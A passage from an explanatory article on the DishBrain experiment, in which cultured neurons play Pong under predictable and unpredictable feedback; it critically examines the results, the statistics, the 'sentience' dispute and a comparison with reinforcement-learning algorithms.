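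Plans for wider use didn't lead to published tests either. VERSES expected to include AXIOM in Genius. According to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary*, the company was also applying its technology to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, but the summary gives no score. On 18 June 2026, VERSES (2026) announced that it intended to stop its AI research and development and look for other lines of business.

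## DishBrain: predictable stimulation as a reward for living neurons

The agents so far were programs whose designers decided what they should optimise. If the free-energy principle is right about living things, neurons should avoid unpredictable input without anyone programming them to. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues tested this with DishBrain, a system that connects neurons in a dish to a simplified version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). The project came from the Australian company Cortical Labs, and Friston was one of the researchers.

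The neurons received predictable electrical stimulation when their paddle hit the ball and unpredictable stimulation when it missed. Their play improved slightly within 20 minutes, but it is much less clear that predictability caused the improvement.

### Connecting neurons to Pong

The researchers grew roughly a million cortical cells on each chip, using cells from mouse embryos in some cultures and from human stem cells in others. The chip's electrodes both record the cells' activity and stimulate them. As Scientific American explained, the cells respond to electrical signals, not to anything on a screen.

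Eight electrodes in a "sensory" region signalled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode encoded the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate encoded its distance, rising from 4 Hz at the far wall to 40 Hz at the paddle. Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the neurons' spikes (brief electrical signals) in two sets of "motor" regions. It moved the paddle up or down depending on which set was more active. The software corrected for uneven activity between the two sets but did no learning of its own, so any learning had to happen in the cells.

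| | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse rate | 100 Hz | 5 Hz |
| Duration | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds, then a 4-second pause |
| Voltage | 75 mV | 150 mV |
| Electrodes | All eight together | Random ones |
| Timing | Regular | Random |
| What happens next | The game continues | The ball restarts in a random direction |

### Why the theory predicts learning

Under the free-energy principle, a culture can lower its free energy by predicting better or by acting. Better prediction can't reduce the surprise of random pulses. If each pulse is equally likely to come from any of the eight electrodes, its location always has a surprise of ln 8, or 2.08 nats. If 5 Hz is the rate for all the electrodes together, a miss brings 20 pulses, with a total surprise of 41.6 nats. The signal after a hit is always the same, so its surprise can fall close to zero. A culture can therefore reduce the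 surprise from random pulses only by missing less often, and Kagan and colleagues predicted that it would learn to return the ball.

An agent with a curiosity reward for prediction error would do the opposite and miss on purpose, to receive more noise.

The experimenters supplied the goal when they chose which outcome would bring noise, so the culture doesn't need an innate expectation of winning at Pong. If they had attached the noise to hits, the theory would predict that cultures learn to miss. This reversed game would have been a strong test, but the study did not include it.

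### How much the cultures improved

The main experiment had 399 sessions, with three kinds of control.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human neurons playing the game | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Mouse neurons playing the game | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Electrical noise on chips without cells | 80 | 6 chips |
| Neurons at rest, with no stimulation | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Simulated random noise | 38 | 3 random seeds |

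The chips without cells were an important control because stimulation pulses can leak into the recording and move the paddle by themselves. After controls seemed to perform well in a pilot study, the researchers made the software ignore motor activity whenever it sent a pulse.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each session with the last 15. Hits per rally rose significantly only in the living cultures that received the game's input, and in the later period both mouse and human cultures had more hits per rally than all three controls. Other measures were less consistent. The rate at which mouse cultures missed the opening ball was not significantly lower than the rate for chips without cells, and human cultures had significantly more long rallies than the simulated noise control but not the other two.

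*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) gives average rally lengths for a slightly larger set of DishBrain sessions. Human cultures improved from 0.65 to 0.85 hits per rally, and mouse cultures from 0.72 to 0.85. Each rally ends with one miss, so the share of balls returned rose from 39% to 46% for human cultures and from 42% to 46% for mouse cultures.

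Cultures at rest did almost as well without any information about the ball. They averaged 0.75 hits per rally, or 43% of balls, in *Critical dynamics arise during structured information presentation* (Habibollahi, Kagan and colleagues, 2023). If the two sets of sessions are comparable, the human cultures started below the resting level, and about half of their improvement only brought them up to it. Kagan and colleagues also found that human cultures began worse than several other groups, and suggest that they may have been exploring at first, or controlling the paddle badly.

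The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The p-value for the human cultures' improvement is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. This figure matches a test that treats all 138 sessions as independent, but the sessions came from only 11 cultures, and those from the same culture are likely to be similar.

When Kagan and colleagues tested the cultures over several days, the cultures seemed to relearn the game in each session rather than retain what they had learned. The researchers had expected this, because cortical cells do not specialise in long-term memory.

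### Random pulses, silence and no feedback

A second experiment, with 486 sessions, compared three feedback conditions. The stimulus condition used the same signals as before. In the silent condition, a hit produced no special signal. A miss was followed by a period without stimulation, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. In the no-feedback condition, a missed ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and play continued. The culture received the ball's position in all three conditions.

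The researchers compared each culture's play with its own play at rest. Only cultures in the stimulus condition improved significantly over time. In the last 15 minutes, they outperformed cultures in the silent condition, which outperformed those with no feedback by a smaller margin. Learning therefore required input that changed as a result of what the culture did, as well as information about the ball.

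Kagan and colleagues argue that this order fits the theory. Random pulses make what follows a miss very unpredictable. When silence follows a miss, only the ball's random restart is uncertain. Without feedback, the ball's starting direction determines its whole path, so a miss adds no uncertainty for the neurons to avoid.

The argument about silence requires the culture to predict the ball well. Silence is as easy to predict as a dark room. If a culture predicts the ball perfectly, continued play carries no surprise and a restart at one of eight equally likely heights carries 2.08 nats of surprise, so the culture should avoid misses. But if it can only narrow each pulse down to two equally likely electrodes, each pulse carries 0.69 nats. Four seconds of play contain at least 16 pulses, or 11.1 nats. Missing the ball would then be less surprising, and the culture should learn to miss. The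 study did not measure how well the cultures predicted the ball.

Habibollahi and colleagues report average results for the same three conditions.

| Condition | Hits per rally | Balls returned |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.749 | 43% |
| No feedback | 0.787 | 44% |
| Silent | 0.868 | 46% |
| Stimulus | 0.898 | 47% |

The difference between the stimulus and silent conditions is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. These figures don't adjust for each culture's resting play or show change over time, so they don't contradict the finding that only the stimulus condition improved. They suggest that the silent condition had about three-quarters of the stimulus condition's advantage over no feedback.

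### Learning without prediction

The signals after a hit and a miss differed in rate, duration, voltage and spread as well as in predictability. The researchers chose the higher voltage for misses because they expected it to make neurons fire whatever state they were in, and so disrupt the culture more. A predictable signal of the same strength might have worked just as well.

To isolate predictability, an experiment would need to use the same electrodes, voltage, duration and number of pulses after hits and misses, and vary only whether the pattern repeated. The silent condition can't replace this test because it removed both the predictable signal after hits and the random pulses after misses, so nobody can tell which of the two the cultures had been learning from.

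Kagan and colleagues describe a simpler mechanism. High firing rates can strengthen the connections between neurons, so the 100 Hz burst may have stabilised the connections that had just produced a hit, while random pulses may have destabilised those that had led to a miss. The researchers see this as a possible way for neurons to carry out the free-energy principle, but the same mechanism could work without any prediction. A burst that strengthens recently active connections might do so even if its pattern were different every time.

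Disruption after misses might even be enough by itself to produce the improvement, without any prediction or response to surprise. Suppose a culture has two possible firing patterns, one that returns 20% of balls and one that returns 60%. It is equally likely to start in either, so at first it returns 40% on average. Each miss has a one-in-ten chance of resetting the culture to one of the two patterns at random. The culture misses twice as often in the worse pattern, so it is twice as likely to leave that pattern and eventually spends two-thirds of its time in the better one. Its average rises to 47%, an improvement about as large as that of the human cultures.

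Habibollahi and colleagues and a 2025 comparison with reinforcement learning both used DishBrain recordings made with the original signals, so neither study distinguishes between these explanations. Some other laboratories send signals through a culture and train an ordinary computer program to classify the culture's responses. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, point out that the neurons in such experiments get no feedback on their performance, and that any improvement may come from the classifier.

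### Looking for surprise in the recordings

Kagan and colleagues also tried to measure surprise inside the cultures. They divided the electrodes into 18 groups and checked whether each group recorded a spike in each tenth of a second. If a group is active in a fraction p of these intervals, its entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The researchers predicted that the entropy of a culture's activity would fall while the culture learned the game and rise after random stimulation. Entropy was lower during play than at rest, and it rose after random stimulation. In the second experiment, however, entropy adjusted for the number of spikes was higher after silence than after random stimulation, even though silence is more predictable. The researchers caution that the entropy of a culture's activity does not necessarily follow that of its input, and they describe their results as supportive but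 not conclusive.

A more basic problem is that this measure depends only on how often the neurons fire, so it captures neither the surprise of the culture's input nor how well the neurons predicted anything. A group that is active in every second interval gets the highest possible score, 0.69 nats, even though its activity is perfectly regular.

Adjusting for the number of spikes can also reverse a comparison. A group active in 10% of intervals has an entropy of 0.33 nats, and one active in 30% has 0.61. Dividing each entropy by the fraction of active intervals gives 3.25 and 2.04, so the quieter group now scores higher. If the cultures fired less when stimulation stopped, the adjustment alone could have raised their score after silence.

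Another weakness of comparing play with rest is that cultures receive stimulation only during play. Habibollahi and colleagues measured how activity spreads through a culture by calculating the average number of neurons active at one moment for each neuron active the moment before. This ratio was 0.914 at rest, 0.956 in the stimulus condition and 0.960 without feedback. Stimulation therefore changed the cultures' activity even in the condition where they did not learn. It could also explain why the 2025 study found that connections between parts of the culture changed during play but not at rest.

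### The dispute over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues concluded that their cultures displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter from 30 researchers, Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) challenged this claim and defended scientists' widespread negative reaction to it. When the study came out, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) had called the results scientifically important but unsurprising, describing them as simple circuit responses.

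In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023), the DishBrain team replied that they had used "sentience" as a technical term, like "surprise" in this theory. Their original paper defines sentience as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. The team also acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier work listed by the critics, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

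Such a broad definition makes the claim easier to defend but much less informative. AXIOM also responds to its input by changing its internal model, so it would arguably count as sentient too. The reply is about terminology and publicity and does not address whether predictability caused the learning.

The study's claim to be first is also open to question. Kagan and colleagues write that no earlier work had established this kind of goal-directed behaviour in a dish, but they cite a 2008 paper by Bakkum, Chao and Potter whose title describes a goal-directed learning task for a cortical network.

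In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) consider the ethical implications if the free-energy principle is correct. Under a theory of consciousness that builds on the principle, systems like DishBrain might eventually be able to suffer. Milford and colleagues accept that DishBrain itself may not be conscious but argue for caution with more advanced versions.

### DishBrain against reinforcement learning

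In 2025, Khajehnejad and colleagues tested whether cultures learn from less experience than standard algorithms do. They compared the cultures with three model-free algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so they gave each algorithm 70 rallies to learn from. They tuned each algorithm's settings and trained it 150 times from different random starting points.

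They tried three kinds of input for the algorithms. The table shows the results when the algorithms received images.

| Player | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, last 15 minutes | Balls returned, last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | 0.651 | 0.854 | 46% |
| Mouse neurons | 0.716 | 0.852 | 46% |
| DQN | 0.709 | 0.738 | 42% |
| A2C | 0.705 | 0.738 | 42% |
| PPO | 0.716 | 0.709 | 41% |

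In the last 15 minutes, the cultures had significantly longer rallies than all three algorithms, whichever input the algorithms used. Given tens of thousands of rallies, the algorithms overtook the cultures. The cultures' advantage was therefore in speed of learning, and the difference after 70 rallies was only four or five balls in every hundred.

Khajehnejad and colleagues acknowledge that these algorithms need a lot of experience and that the result is not surprising. They suggest comparing against faster-learning methods in future. BBF and DreamerV3, the agents AXIOM was compared with, would be stronger baselines.

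The other two kinds of input put the algorithms at a disadvantage. The first, which was meant to resemble the cultures' input, gave the ball's position on the screen but not the paddle's, whereas the cultures' stimulation showed where the ball was relative to the paddle. An agent that doesn't know where its paddle is can't tell which way to move it. The second gave only the changes in the ball's and paddle's positions between two frames, which show how they are moving but not where they are. The image input also consisted of the difference between two frames, so a paddle that stayed still would disappear from it, but it contained enough information for the algorithms to learn eventually.

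The researchers also tested an active inference agent. With a memory of seven past steps, it did about as well as the cultures of human neurons, but with a memory of three it did not improve significantly. The agent keeps an estimate of risk, which starts at 0.55 and falls when it receives a positive reward from the game. It becomes less likely to repeat its recent actions while the estimate is above 0.5, and more likely to repeat them once the estimate drops below 0.5. Because the agent learned from an ordinary reward, its success is not evidence that predictable stimulation can act as a reward.
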